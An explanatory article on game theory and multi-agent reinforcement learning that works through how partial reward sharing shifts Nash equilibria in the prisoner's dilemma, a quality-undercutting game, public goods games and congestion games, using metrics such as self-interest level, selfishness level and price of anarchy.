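# Do Learning AI Agents Settle at Nash Equilibria When Their Rewards Are Partly Shared?

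## What a Nash equilibrium predicts and what it means to share rewards

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per participant in a game, from which no participant gains by changing its own strategy alone. It is the standard prediction of where self-interested participants end up when each one's best choice depends on what the others do. The prediction now matters for software too, because pricing programs and trading agents act alongside one another. Many such agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that brought more of it. When several agents learn at once, each one's reward depends on the others' behaviour, and their designers may also give each agent part of the others' rewards. The game, the learning rule and the amount of sharing determine whether the agents settle at a Nash equilibrium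 and how well they do there as a group.

### The prisoner's dilemma

A game consists of agents, the actions open to each, and the reward each receives for every combination of actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) uses the following rewards, with the row agent's first.

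| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent earns 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever its partner does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But cooperating adds 3 to the partner's reward, so two cooperators earn 6 in total, while two defectors earn only 2.

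A strategy is an agent's rule for choosing actions, and it may involve chance, such as cooperating with probability 0.7. A best response is a strategy that earns an agent the most it can get against the other agents' strategies. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) defines an equilibrium point as a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the rest. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection is the best response to every strategy, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. It is also a strict equilibrium, meaning that any agent that changes its strategy alone ends up worse off (here, switching to cooperation lowers its reward from 1 to 0). Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either agent would gain 1 by defecting. Researchers often use a looser standard, the approximate equilibrium, which allows an agent to gain up to a small tolerance δ by changing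 its strategy alone. Mutual cooperation would qualify only if δ were at least 1, which is not small when rewards range from 0 to 4.

Nash proved in the same note that every game with finitely many agents and actions has at least one equilibrium if agents may randomise. Matching pennies shows why randomising matters. Two agents each show heads or tails; one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. In each of the four possible outcomes, the loser would have done better by showing the other side, so the only equilibrium has both agents choosing at random with equal odds. Nash added that two equilibria of the same game can give the agents different expected rewards, except in two-agent games where one side's gain is the other's loss. This makes equilibrium much harder to use as a forecast.

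*The Nash equilibrium* (Holt and Roth, 2004) describes a Nash equilibrium as advice that each player would do well to follow if the others follow theirs, as an agreement that needs no outside enforcement, and as a possible stable point of a process in which individuals keep adjusting to one another. Learning agents fit the last description best, since it requires no more rationality than a tendency to move towards higher reward. But the definition of equilibrium only identifies points where this adjustment could stop and doesn't describe how agents would reach them. *Games with Rational and Herding Players* (2026) notes that learning cannot reach some Nash equilibria and sometimes converges to outcomes that are not Nash equilibria.

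Researchers have questioned how well Nash equilibrium predicts behaviour since the concept was introduced. In January 1950, the mathematicians Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood ran an experiment at the RAND Corporation to show that it would not necessarily predict behaviour well. Their game became the prisoner's dilemma, and people in that experiment and many later ones often cooperated to some extent. Holt and Roth report that players in other laboratory games converge on the equilibrium quickly.

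### How independent learners work

Most environments in which AI agents learn last for many steps, and earlier choices affect later ones. The usual model is a Markov game. At each step, the agents observe all or part of the state and act simultaneously. Their joint action and chance then determine the next state, and each agent receives its own reward. An agent's strategy, called a policy in reinforcement learning, assigns probabilities to its actions in each state. The agent tries to maximise its return, which is the sum of its rewards over time, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher γ gives later rewards more weight.

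*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) studies a game of this kind called Commons Harvest, in which seven agents pick apples, each worth 1 to the picker. Apples grow back more slowly when fewer remain in a patch, and a bare patch never recovers. A Nash equilibrium in these games is defined by return instead of reward. The agents' policies are in equilibrium if no agent can raise its own return by switching to another policy. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) credits Fink and Takahashi with showing in 1964 that discounted games with finitely many states and actions always have an equilibrium in policies that depend only on the current state.

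The simplest way to train several agents is independent learning, in which each agent learns as if it were alone. The standard textbook, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024), divides independent learners that use deep neural networks into those that estimate the value of actions and those that adjust a policy directly.

Q-learning is a value-estimating method. The agent keeps a table that estimates, for each action in each state, the return it can expect if it takes that action now and chooses well afterwards. After each step, it adds the reward it just received to γ times the highest estimate in the new state, and moves its old estimate towards that total by a fraction called the learning rate. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, there are no future rewards to count, so an agent that values defection at 2 and receives 4 for defecting against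 a cooperator will raise its estimate to 2.2 if its learning rate is 0.1. The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε, the exploration rate, it picks at random so that it keeps gathering evidence about the alternatives.

A policy-gradient learner works on the probabilities themselves. It samples actions, sees what return follows, and makes the actions that did better than usual more likely. The prisoner's dilemma makes the direction of travel easy to compute. If an agent cooperates with probability p and its partner with probability q, the agent's expected reward is

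1 − p + 3q.

The slope in p is −1 for every value of q. A learner that follows this slope to increase its own expected reward therefore lowers p until it never cooperates. Its partner does the same, and the pair reaches the Nash equilibrium. Willis and colleagues train their apple pickers with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular neural-network method from this family.

An independent learner treats its partners as part of its surroundings. Garrido-Merchán explains that this is legitimate if the partners' policies stay fixed, because the agent then faces an ordinary single-agent problem and the theory of single-agent learning applies in full. If the partners are learning too, the problem changes while the agent is solving it, and its estimates average over behaviour the partners have since abandoned. The single-round prisoner's dilemma doesn't reveal this difficulty, because defection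 is the best action whatever the partner does. In most games the best action depends on what the others currently do, so convergence must be proved or shown by experiment.

### What it means to share rewards

In any game of interest the agents' rewards are interdependent, since one agent's actions affect what another can earn. Commons Harvest is an example. Each picker keeps the full value of its apple while everyone bears the cost of slower regrowth, yet no agent receives anything from an apple that another agent picks. Partly shared reward is a stronger condition: an agent's own reward includes a portion of what the others earned. Willis and colleagues give this an exact form. Each of n agents keeps a fraction s of its original reward Rᵢ, which they call its self-interest, and the rest goes in equal parts to the other agents. After the exchange agent i has

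Rᵢ′ = s·Rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) · (sum of the other agents' rewards).

At s = 1, each agent keeps everything it earns. At s = 1/n, every agent receives the average of all n agents' rewards, so they all pursue the same total. This is called a team reward. Values in between produce mixed-motive games, in which the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Many games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, are mixed-motive even without sharing.

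With two agents and s = 0.9, a lone defector in the prisoner's dilemma keeps 3.6 of its 4 and passes 0.4 to its partner. The rewards for mutual cooperation and mutual defection stay at 3 and 1, because each agent gives away as much as it gets. Defection is still the best response to either action (3.6 against 3, and 1 against 0.4), so mutual defection remains the equilibrium. At s = 1/2, which is full sharing for two agents, both receive 2 whenever exactly one of them cooperates. Cooperation is now the best response to either action (3 against 2, and 2 against 1), so mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium. The self-interest level s*, the largest s at which every agent prefers to cooperate, lies between these two values, and equilibrium analysis can locate it.

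Sharing of this kind redistributes rewards without changing their total for any joint behaviour. The cooperative outcome, the joint behaviour that maximises the sum of all agents' original rewards, is therefore the same at every s. The incentives do change, and the equilibria may change with them. A claim that learners "reached a Nash equilibrium" is thus incomplete unless it specifies which rewards it refers to. For example, mutual cooperation at s = 1/2 is an equilibrium under the shared rewards but not under the original ones.

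The formula also assumes that the agents commit in advance to sharing one fixed proportion of their rewards. Willis and colleagues contrast this with schemes in which agents decide on transfers during play, as additional actions. Those schemes can make transfers depend on how agents behave, but they enlarge the set of strategies and make the game harder to analyse.

### One interaction, several games

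Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. An analyst can model each round as a separate game, the whole series as one repeated game, or the choice of learning rule as a game. These models have different equilibria, even though the table of rewards stays the same.

In the repeated game a strategy can respond to the past. Grim trigger is the harshest simple example: cooperate until the partner defects, then defect forever. If both agents use it, each earns 3 in every round, for a return of 3/(1 − γ). An agent that defects gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, a return of 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good when

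3/(1 − γ) ≥ 4 + γ/(1 − γ), or 3 ≥ 4 − 3γ, or γ ≥ 1/3.

At γ = 0.2, defecting returns more than cooperating (4.25 against 3.75), but at γ = 0.5 cooperating returns more (6 against 5). The threat is credible because permanent defection by both sides is itself an equilibrium once triggered. The threshold depends on the rewards. In Garrido-Merchán's version, the lone defector gets 5, and grim trigger sustains cooperation only if γ is at least 1/2. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's previous move and so punishes more briefly, needs a γ of at least 2/3 in that version. If the lone defector gets 4 instead, tit-for-tat's threshold is 1/3, the same as grim trigger's.

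Grim trigger is one of a great many equilibria. Game theorists call the general results about them "folk theorems". Garrido-Merchán states Fudenberg and Maskin's version, which assumes that the agents see each other's past actions and share a source of random numbers. It concerns the combinations of average rewards that the game can produce and that give each agent more than the others could limit it to. If these combinations vary in enough independent directions, as they do in the prisoner's dilemma, then for any such combination, some equilibrium of the repeated game yields it when γ is close enough to 1.

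An agent that always defects can hold its partner's average reward to at most 1. Sufficiently patient agents can therefore sustain, in equilibrium, any feasible pair of averages in which both exceed 1. Both could average 3, or one could average almost 3.67 and the other barely more than 1. For the uneven split, they would both cooperate about a third of the time, and the first would defect while the second cooperated the rest of the time. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

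All of this requires agents that remember past rounds. Agents whose policies ignore the past can sustain only the equilibria of the single round, however patient they are. Garrido-Merchán concludes that a reported rate of cooperation reflects the experimenter's choice of memory and discount factor at least as much as the learning algorithm. Two studies can therefore report different rates for the same algorithm on the same dilemma only because these settings differ.

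Another question is whether players would want to use a given learning rule at all. *Is Knowledge Power?* (2024) defines a meta-game in which each player chooses an algorithm and receives the average reward that the algorithm earns over a long run of play. At an equilibrium of this meta-game, neither player would gain by switching algorithms. *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (2015) questions whether each player has an incentive to adopt a rule that reliably leads to the single-round equilibrium when everyone else adopts such a rule.

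Whether selfish learning prevails can depend on how fast learning rules evolve relative to the strategies they produce. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021), learning rules compete with one another. Selfish learning prevailed when the rules evolved about as fast as the strategies. When the rules evolved much more slowly, other rules displaced it in most of the games studied. The exceptions were games in which selfish learners generally do well as a group.

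Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a game in which two people each submit a computer program that can read the other's source code before choosing an action. If both submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, cooperation is an equilibrium even in a single round. This equilibrium is fragile, because any difference in code leads to defection. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) also describes a two-level game, in which language models play a base game while their deployers play another by choosing which model to use. Two models could be at an equilibrium of the base game even though one deployer would do better with a different model.

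### How the prediction can fail, and how to measure it

Learners may never settle. In matching pennies, agents that always choose the action they currently estimate to be best cycle through the four outcomes for as long as training lasts. Their average reward can look steady throughout, so a flat learning curve is poor evidence that their behaviour has stopped changing.

Learning agents may also settle somewhere that is not a Nash equilibrium. *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (2026) tested this in a large population of deep reinforcement learners. Once the agents' policies had become stable, the researchers froze the population, picked one agent at random, and trained it from scratch against the rest. They ran this test on three agents. In some settings, the newly trained agents earned up to 20% more than before. The paper describes this as unsurprising, because even learners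 with much stronger guarantees are only sure to reach a coarse correlated equilibrium, a broader category that includes every Nash equilibrium and many other outcomes.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma has many equilibria when the agents are patient. They could end up with almost any division of the gains from cooperation, or with no gains, so predicting that they will reach "an equilibrium" rules out very little. The open question is which equilibrium they reach, known as equilibrium selection, and the answer depends on where they start and how they learn.

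Two measurements help distinguish these cases. Exploitability is how much an agent could gain by retraining while the others' strategies stay fixed. It is zero at a Nash equilibrium, and with several agents, researchers can report either the largest gain or the sum of the gains. The shortfall is the total reward in the cooperative outcome minus the total the agents actually earn. The table shows both measurements for the repeated prisoner's dilemma with γ = 0.5 and no reward sharing, averaged per round with later rounds discounted by γ.

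| Strategies | Exploitability (largest gain) | Shortfall from the total of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both always defect | 0 | 4 |
| One always cooperates, one always defects | 1 | 2 |
| Both always cooperate | 1 | 0 |
| Both play grim trigger | 0 | 0 |

The last two pairs both cooperate in every round, so their records are identical. Only a test against a defector can tell them apart, because unconditional cooperators keep cooperating even when the other player defects. Watching learners play each other therefore cannot establish that they have reached an equilibrium.

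Exploitability also has weaknesses. A retrained agent finds only the improvements its learning algorithm can discover, so its failure to improve is evidence of equilibrium, not proof. Low exploitability can also mislead. Garrido-Merchán warns that an approximate equilibrium may be far from every exact one, in both the agents' strategies and their rewards. The usual test also holds the other agents' policies fixed, so it tests for an equilibrium between policies. To test for an equilibrium between learning rules, an experimenter would have to change one agent's rule and let the others keep learning in response.

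## What equilibrium analysis says about partly shared rewards

In small games, we can use simple algebra to predict, before training any agents, exactly where reward sharing changes the equilibria. We can then compare the agents' learned behavior with that prediction.

### Common and opposed interests

With two agents, every pair of rewards has a part that the agents have in common and a part on which they are opposed:

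P = (R₁ + R₂)/2 and Z = (R₁ − R₂)/2.

Agent 1's reward is P + Z and agent 2's is P − Z, so P is the part both agents receive equally and Z is the part one gains at the other's expense. Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai use the same split in their cooperative-competitive value, or "Coco value", for two-player games. A player's Coco value is the highest P the players can reach together plus what that player would get if both played optimally for Z alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, this comes to 3 each. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes the Coco value as a point around which two players could negotiate the fair value of a joint action. Agents that only share rewards have no agreement about their actions, so their incentives still determine the outcome.

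Putting P and Z into the sharing formula gives

R₁′ = s(P + Z) + (1 − s)(P − Z) = P + (2s − 1)Z, and R₂′ = P − (2s − 1)Z.

Sharing therefore leaves the common part unchanged and shrinks the opposed part. 80% of the opposed part remains at s = 0.9, half at s = 3/4, and none at s = 1/2. The prisoner's dilemma splits as follows.

| Agent 1, agent 2 | Rewards | P | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 3 | 0 |
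| Cooperate, defect | 0, 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

When agent 1 switches from cooperating to defecting, P falls by 1 and Z rises by 2, whatever agent 2 does. The switch therefore changes agent 1's shared reward by

−1 + 2(2s − 1) = 4s − 3.

This is positive when s is above 3/4 and negative when s is below it, and by symmetry the same holds for agent 2. Above 3/4, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Below 3/4, cooperation is dominant (the best response to every action of the partner), so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. At exactly 3/4, neither agent's choice affects its own shared reward, so all four outcomes are equilibria. The self-interest level s* of this game is therefore 3/4, as Willis and colleagues also find. Cooperation requires each agent to give up a quarter of its reward, half of what full sharing would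 take. The change is abrupt, since mutual defection is still the only equilibrium when agents give away 24% of their rewards.

Repetition blurs this threshold. Suppose s is above 3/4 and both agents play grim trigger. Cooperating earns 3 in every round, while defecting earns 4s once and 1 from then on, so cooperation is an equilibrium when

γ ≥ (4s − 3)/(4s − 1).

The discount factor has to be at least 1/3 without sharing, about 0.23 at s = 0.9, and about 0.09 at s = 0.8. A little sharing can therefore greatly reduce how patient the agents need to be. But repetition weakens the guarantee of cooperation when s is below 3/4. At s = 0.6, two very patient agents could take turns defecting, for an average of 2 each. If one broke the pattern, the other would defect permanently, leaving the first with at most 1.6 per round afterwards. This is a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game even though cooperation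 is dominant in a single round. Willis and colleagues show that s* stays the same if the number of rounds is finite, because agents can then reason backwards from the last round. Their argument does not extend to play without a known end.

A similar split works for n agents. If A is the average of all the original rewards, then

Rᵢ′ = A + (ns − 1)/(n − 1) · (Rᵢ − A).

Each agent receives the group average plus a reduced version of its own distance from that average. At s = 1/n the distance disappears.

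### A bad equilibrium between nearly aligned agents

Agents with mostly common interests do not always have good equilibria. Conitzer and Oesterheld give an example in which two AI agents each provide one part of a service. Each agent chooses a quality from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its weaker part, so its quality q is the lower of the two choices, and q is all that people care about. Each agent receives q, plus a bonus b = 4 if its own choice is the lower one. If the choices tie, each gets half the bonus. The table below shows some of the rewards, with the row agent's reward first.

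| | 7 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **7** | 9, 9 | 6, 10 | 5, 9 | 0, 4 |
| **6** | 10, 6 | 8, 8 | 5, 9 | 0, 4 |
| **5** | 9, 5 | 9, 5 | 7, 7 | 0, 4 |
| **0** | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both agents choose 7, each gets 9. If one then drops to 6 while the other stays at 7, it loses 1 in quality but gains 2 in bonus, so its reward rises to 10. An agent gains 1 in the same way by dropping one level from any tie above 0. When both choose 0, neither can go lower, and an agent that raises its quality alone loses its half of the bonus without improving the service. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to choose 0, which is the worst outcome.

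A stronger argument reaches the same conclusion without assuming that the agents are at an equilibrium. Choosing 7 is never a best response. If the partner might choose 6 or 7, then 6 is better, and if the partner will certainly choose 5 or less, then matching the highest quality it might choose is better. An agent that expects its partner to see this can assume that the partner won't choose 7. Then 6 is never a best response either, for the same reason, and the reasoning continues down to 0.

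Each agent's reward is always within 4 of q, and a longer scale can make this gap an arbitrarily small fraction of q's range. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, the gap would be at most 0.4% of the range, and the only equilibrium would still be 0. Conitzer and Oesterheld conclude that aligning each agent with human objectives is not enough to align the whole system. They add that the same table could describe two agents that are each perfectly aligned with a different group of people, if the groups' objectives conflict slightly.

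The collapse depends on the size of the bonus relative to one step in quality. Undercutting by one step gains b/2 − 1, so it raises an agent's reward only when b is greater than 2. With a smaller bonus, every tie is an equilibrium, including 7, 7. Economists call this game the Traveler's Dilemma, which Kaushik Basu described in 1994. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) cites a large experimental literature in which people tend to cooperate in this game and similar ones rather than play as the equilibrium predicts.

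Sharing changes the prediction, though less than it does in the prisoner's dilemma. The common part P equals q + 2 for every pair of choices. The agents' interests conflict only in Z, which is 2 or −2 depending on which agent chose the lower quality, and 0 for a tie. After sharing, the agent with the lower choice gets q + 4s, the agent with the higher choice gets q + 4(1 − s), and tied agents get q + 2 each. If one agent moves away from a tie, its reward changes by 4s − 3 if it goes one step lower and by 2 − 4s if it goes higher. The table lists the equilibria in which agents do not randomise.

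| Self-interest s | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Above 3/4 | Only 0, 0 |
| Exactly 3/4 | All eight ties, but only 0, 0 is strict |
| Between 1/2 and 3/4 | All eight ties, all of them strict |
| 1/2 (full sharing) | All eight ties, but only 7, 7 is strict |

The threshold is 3/4, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but here crossing it adds good equilibria without removing the bad one. Between 1/2 and 3/4, an agent whose partner chooses 0 still does best by choosing 0. Even at full sharing, where both agents' rewards match exactly what people want, 0, 0 is still a weak equilibrium, because an agent that switches alone cannot improve the service and so neither gains nor loses. Which of the eight ties the agents would reach depends on how they learn.

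The two games differ because a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma raises the total reward by 2 whatever its partner does, while a higher quality in the quality game helps only if the partner's quality is higher too. Willis and colleagues' definition of a social dilemma requires cooperation to raise the total reward regardless of what the others do. When this condition holds, full sharing always makes cooperation dominant. The quality game doesn't meet the condition, so full sharing isn't guaranteed to make cooperation dominant there.

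### Measuring the gap

The best-known measures of how much a group loses at equilibrium are the price of anarchy and the price of stability. The price of anarchy is the total reward in the cooperative outcome divided by the total at the worst Nash equilibrium, and the price of stability uses the best Nash equilibrium instead. Both are 6/2 = 3 in the prisoner's dilemma and 18/4 = 4.5 in the quality game. When s falls below 3/4 in the quality game, the price of stability drops to 1 because 7, 7 becomes an equilibrium, but the price of anarchy stays at 4.5 all the way to full sharing.

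These ratios depend on where zero is set on the reward scale. Subtracting 1 from every reward in the prisoner's dilemma changes no agent's incentives, but the total reward at equilibrium becomes 0 and the price of anarchy becomes infinite. The ratios also don't measure how much the rewards would have to change for cooperation to become an equilibrium.

Apt and Schäfer designed the selfishness level to measure this. They add α times the group's total reward to each agent's own reward and look for the smallest α at which some cooperative outcome is a Nash equilibrium. To find it, they take each profitable deviation from the cooperative outcome and divide the deviator's gain by the loss in the total. The largest of these ratios is the selfishness level, provided that no agent can profit by moving to another outcome with the same total. In the prisoner's dilemma a lone defector gains 1 and the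 total falls from 6 to 4, so the level is 1/2. In the quality game, undercutting from 7, 7 gains 1 and lowers the total from 18 to 16, which also gives 1/2. An agent with this modified reward puts a weight of 1 + α on its own reward and α on each of the others', so the equivalent self-interest is

s = (1 + α)/(1 + nα).

For two agents and α = 1/2, this is 3/4, in agreement with the thresholds above.

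Apt and Schäfer use a family of prisoner's dilemmas to prove that the amount of sharing needed to escape a bad equilibrium (the selfishness level) is unrelated to how bad that equilibrium is (the price of stability). In each game, mutual cooperation gives each player 1, and a lone defector gets 1.5 while its partner gets 0. The selfishness level is 1, because the defector's gain of 0.5 equals the loss in the total. Mutual defection can give each player any amount between 0 and 1 without changing the selfishness level, but the price of stability is 2 if that amount is 0.5 and 100 if it is 0.01.

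Apt and Schäfer's selfishness level requires only that some equilibrium be optimal, while the self-interest level s* of Willis and colleagues is stricter and requires cooperation to be dominant. In the stag hunt, two cooperators get 4 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone cooperator gets 0 while its partner gets 3. Mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium without sharing, so the selfishness level is 0. But mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and an agent that expects its partner to defect will defect too unless s is below 2/3. In the game of chicken, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 0 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while its partner gets 1. Both standards give the same threshold in this game. The table compares the four games, counting only equilibria without randomisation. The two ratios are for agents that do not share. In the last two columns, s is the limiting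 value, at which some agents may be indifferent.

| Game | Price of anarchy | Price of stability | Selfishness level | Largest s at which the cooperative outcome is an equilibrium | Largest s at which cooperation is dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 3 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Chicken | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Quality game | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 |

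Dominance is the safer standard for predicting what agents will do, since it doesn't rely on their correctly anticipating each other. It is also harder to meet, and in some games no amount of equal sharing achieves it. Willis and colleagues construct a three-agent game in which the total reward is highest when exactly two agents cooperate. At s = 3/5, all three outcomes with two cooperators are equilibria, but the agents still have to settle which of them defects. Equal sharing doesn't determine this because it treats them all alike.

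### How the required sharing changes with group size

The effect of the number of agents depends on who benefits from cooperation. Willis and colleagues extend the prisoner's dilemma to larger groups. In their version, a defector gains 1, while a cooperator provides 3, split equally among the other agents. Cooperation is then dominant when s, the share of its own reward each agent keeps, is below 3/(n + 2), where n is the number of agents. This threshold is 3/4 for two agents, 3/5 for three and 1/3 for seven. In a group of 100, each agent would have to give away about 97% of its reward.

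Apt and Schäfer study a version in which a cooperator provides the full benefit to every other agent. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, the selfishness level is 1/(3n − 4), which falls from 1/2 for two agents to 1/26 for ten. They infer that the dilemma becomes less acute as the group grows. However, these levels convert to a self-interest of 3/4 for every n, so each agent must still give up a quarter of its own reward. The selfishness level falls because it is a fraction of the total reward, which covers more agents as the group grows. A larger group therefore makes the dilemma easier when measured by selfishness level, but not when measured by self-interest.

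In a public goods game, each agent decides how much of its money to put into a common pot, which is multiplied by k and split equally among all n agents. A contribution of 1 returns only k/n to the contributor, and contributing becomes the dominant strategy when s falls below k/n. In their later work on Markov games, Willis and colleagues add a version with diminishing returns, where contributions up to some limit earn a higher multiplier than those above it. With four agents and multipliers of 3 and 2, agents contribute nothing when s is above 3/4, up to the limit when s is between 1/2 and 3/4, and everything when s is below 1/2. Sharing rewards can therefore produce partial cooperation when agents can choose how much to cooperate. Most Markov games have no table of rewards from which to compute such thresholds, so Willis and colleagues estimate them by training agents.

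Agents can often share much less of their reward if they share only with those whose choices affect them. In another of Willis and colleagues' three-agent games, the agents stand in a circle and each cooperator gives 3 to its neighbour on one side. Equal sharing requires s below 3/5, as before. But if each agent shares only with the neighbour whose choice affects it, a quarter of its reward is enough, whatever the size of the circle. Willis and colleagues find the arrangement that requires the least sharing in a given game by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. The number of constraints grows exponentially with the number of agents.

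They also point out that agents may not want to agree to share rewards. In chicken, an agent that already expects its partner to cooperate can defect and get 4, but if it agreed to share, it would cooperate and get 3. The self-interest level is the amount of sharing that would make cooperation rational, but agreeing to share may not be rational for every agent.

Some games have an infinite selfishness level. In Apt and Schäfer's tragedy of the commons, each agent takes a fraction of a resource, and each unit taken is worth 1 minus the total fraction taken by everyone. The group does best when the total is 1/2. If one agent then takes slightly more, its own reward rises in proportion to the extra amount, but the group's total reward falls only in proportion to the square of that amount. The ratio of gain to loss grows without limit as the extra amount shrinks, so no finite α makes the optimum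 an equilibrium. Apt and Schäfer interpret this to mean that sharing the total reward cannot bring about cooperation in such games.

That reading is too pessimistic if near-optimal behaviour is good enough. Two selfish agents have an equilibrium in which each takes a third of the resource, and together they earn 89% of the best possible total. In the corresponding equilibrium at s = 2/3, each takes 2/7 and together they earn 98%. An infinite level here means that only full sharing makes the exact optimum an equilibrium, but partial sharing can still recover most of the loss.

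### When altruism makes equilibria worse

More sharing can make the worst equilibrium worse, although it did not in any of the games so far. In a congestion game, agents choose among facilities, such as roads or machines, that cost each user more as more agents use them. *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2014) models a partly altruistic agent as one that minimises (1 − w) times its own cost plus w times the total cost. This is equivalent to sharing costs, with w = (1 − s)/((n − 1)s), so w = 0 is no sharing and w = 1 is full sharing.

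Since agents now minimise costs, the price of anarchy is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. Chen and colleagues credit Caragiannis and colleagues with an exact result for games in which a finite number of agents all have the same w and costs rise linearly with use. In their notation the price of anarchy over all such games is

(5 + 4w)/(2 + w).

It rises from 2.5 for selfish agents to 3 for fully altruistic ones.

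A small example shows how this can happen. Three drivers share six roads. On each of the main roads A1, A2 and A3, every driver's delay is 1.5 times the number of drivers on that road. On each of the side roads B1, B2 and B3, the delay equals the number of drivers. Driver 1 can take a short route along A1 and B1, or a long route along A2, A3 and B2. The other drivers have the same options with the numbers rotated. Each driver's total delay is 2.5 if everyone takes the short route and 7 if everyone takes the long route, 2.8 times as much.

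If all three drivers are on the long route and driver 1 switches, its own cost falls from 7 to 6.5, but the combined cost of the other two rises by 1. A selfish driver would switch. The second driver can then cut its cost from 7 to 4 by switching, and the third from 8 to 2.5. This brings the group to the best outcome, which is the only equilibrium without randomisation when drivers are selfish. If the drivers share costs with s at or below 1/2, the first driver no longer gains from switching, because the harm to the others counts for at least as much as its own saving, and everyone taking the long route becomes an equilibrium.

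Chen and colleagues explain the general result in the same way. An altruistic agent also considers how its move would affect other agents, so more states are stable. Some of the additional stable states are bad, which raises the price of anarchy. Others can be good, and they show that the price of stability in these games is at most 2/(1 + w), which falls from 2 to 1 as altruism increases.

The effect can be much larger when agents split the cost of shared facilities. Suppose n agents split the cost M of an expensive facility, although one that costs 1 would serve them all. A selfish agent leaves for the cheaper facility once its share M/n exceeds 1. An altruistic agent also counts the M that the others would still have to pay, so it stays as long as M is at most n/(1 − w). With ten agents, the group can be stuck paying 10 times the necessary cost if they are selfish and 20 times if w = 1/2.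 At w = 1, the overpayment has no limit. As in the quality game, the agents would have to move together to escape, and caring about the total does not make a lone move worthwhile.

The price of anarchy for a class of games is set by the worst game in the class, so these results don't show that altruism does harm in a typical congestion game. In some classes, altruism improves even the worst case. If each agent is a negligible part of the traffic and costs are linear, Chen and colleagues' bound falls from 4/3 to 1 as w rises from 0 to 1. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) reports a similar improvement, with a bound of 4/(3 + w), when each agent chooses one facility from the same set. According to the 2014 article, no systematic real-world study has established which pattern is more common.

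Altruism can also remove equilibria. In *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games*, Hoefer and Skopalik find that games with altruistic agents often have no equilibrium without randomisation, and that deciding whether one exists is computationally intractable in general. An equilibrium without randomisation always exists, however, if each facility's delay is a constant plus an amount proportional to its use. The games then remain potential games, in which a single function tracks every agent's gain from changing its own strategy. In a finite potential game, this function has a highest point, where no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy.

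### Replacing rewards with values

Reward sharing changes how much weight agents put on each other's rewards. A designer might instead care about something that no agent's reward measures, such as equality. Montes and Sierra (2020), in *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, propose an equilibrium concept for this case. Each agent has a value, and a preference function scores every step of the game between −1 and 1 by how well it serves that value. An agent's alignment is its average score over all the ways the game could unfold. An alignment equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game whose payoffs are these alignment scores, so no agent can raise its own alignment by changing its strategy alone.

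Montes and Sierra apply the concept to ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 6 each, mutual defection pays 3 each, and a lone defector gets 9 while its partner gets 0. They consider two values. The score for equality depends on the rewards x₁ and x₂ that the agents have accumulated:

1 − 2|x₁ − x₂|/(x₁ + x₂).

The score for equality is 1 if the agents have equal amounts and −1 if one agent has everything. The score for personal gain is −1, −1/3, 1/3 or 1 for a reward of 0, 3, 6 or 9. This score just rescales the reward, so two agents that value personal gain are playing the ordinary game.

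The researchers first let each agent cooperate with a fixed probability and estimated alignment from 10,000 simulated plays. If both agents value personal gain, the only equilibrium is that both always defect. If both value equality, any pair of equal cooperation probabilities is an equilibrium. This includes always cooperating, but also always defecting, since getting 3 each is as equal as getting 6 each. If one agent values gain and the other equality, the first always defects and the second copies it. So two agents with the same objective can again have a bad equilibrium, here because the objective doesn't measure how much they earn.

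In a second set of strategies, one agent reacts to the previous round, while the other, random agent still cooperates with a fixed probability. The reactive agent chooses between tit-for-tat, "mostly cooperate" (defect only after mutual defection) and "mostly defect" (cooperate only after mutual cooperation), and its first move is random. When both agents value equality, the random agent always cooperates in equilibrium, and the reactive agent uses either tit-for-tat or "mostly cooperate". Montes and Sierra report cooperation whenever the reactive agent values equality, and defection whenever it values gain.

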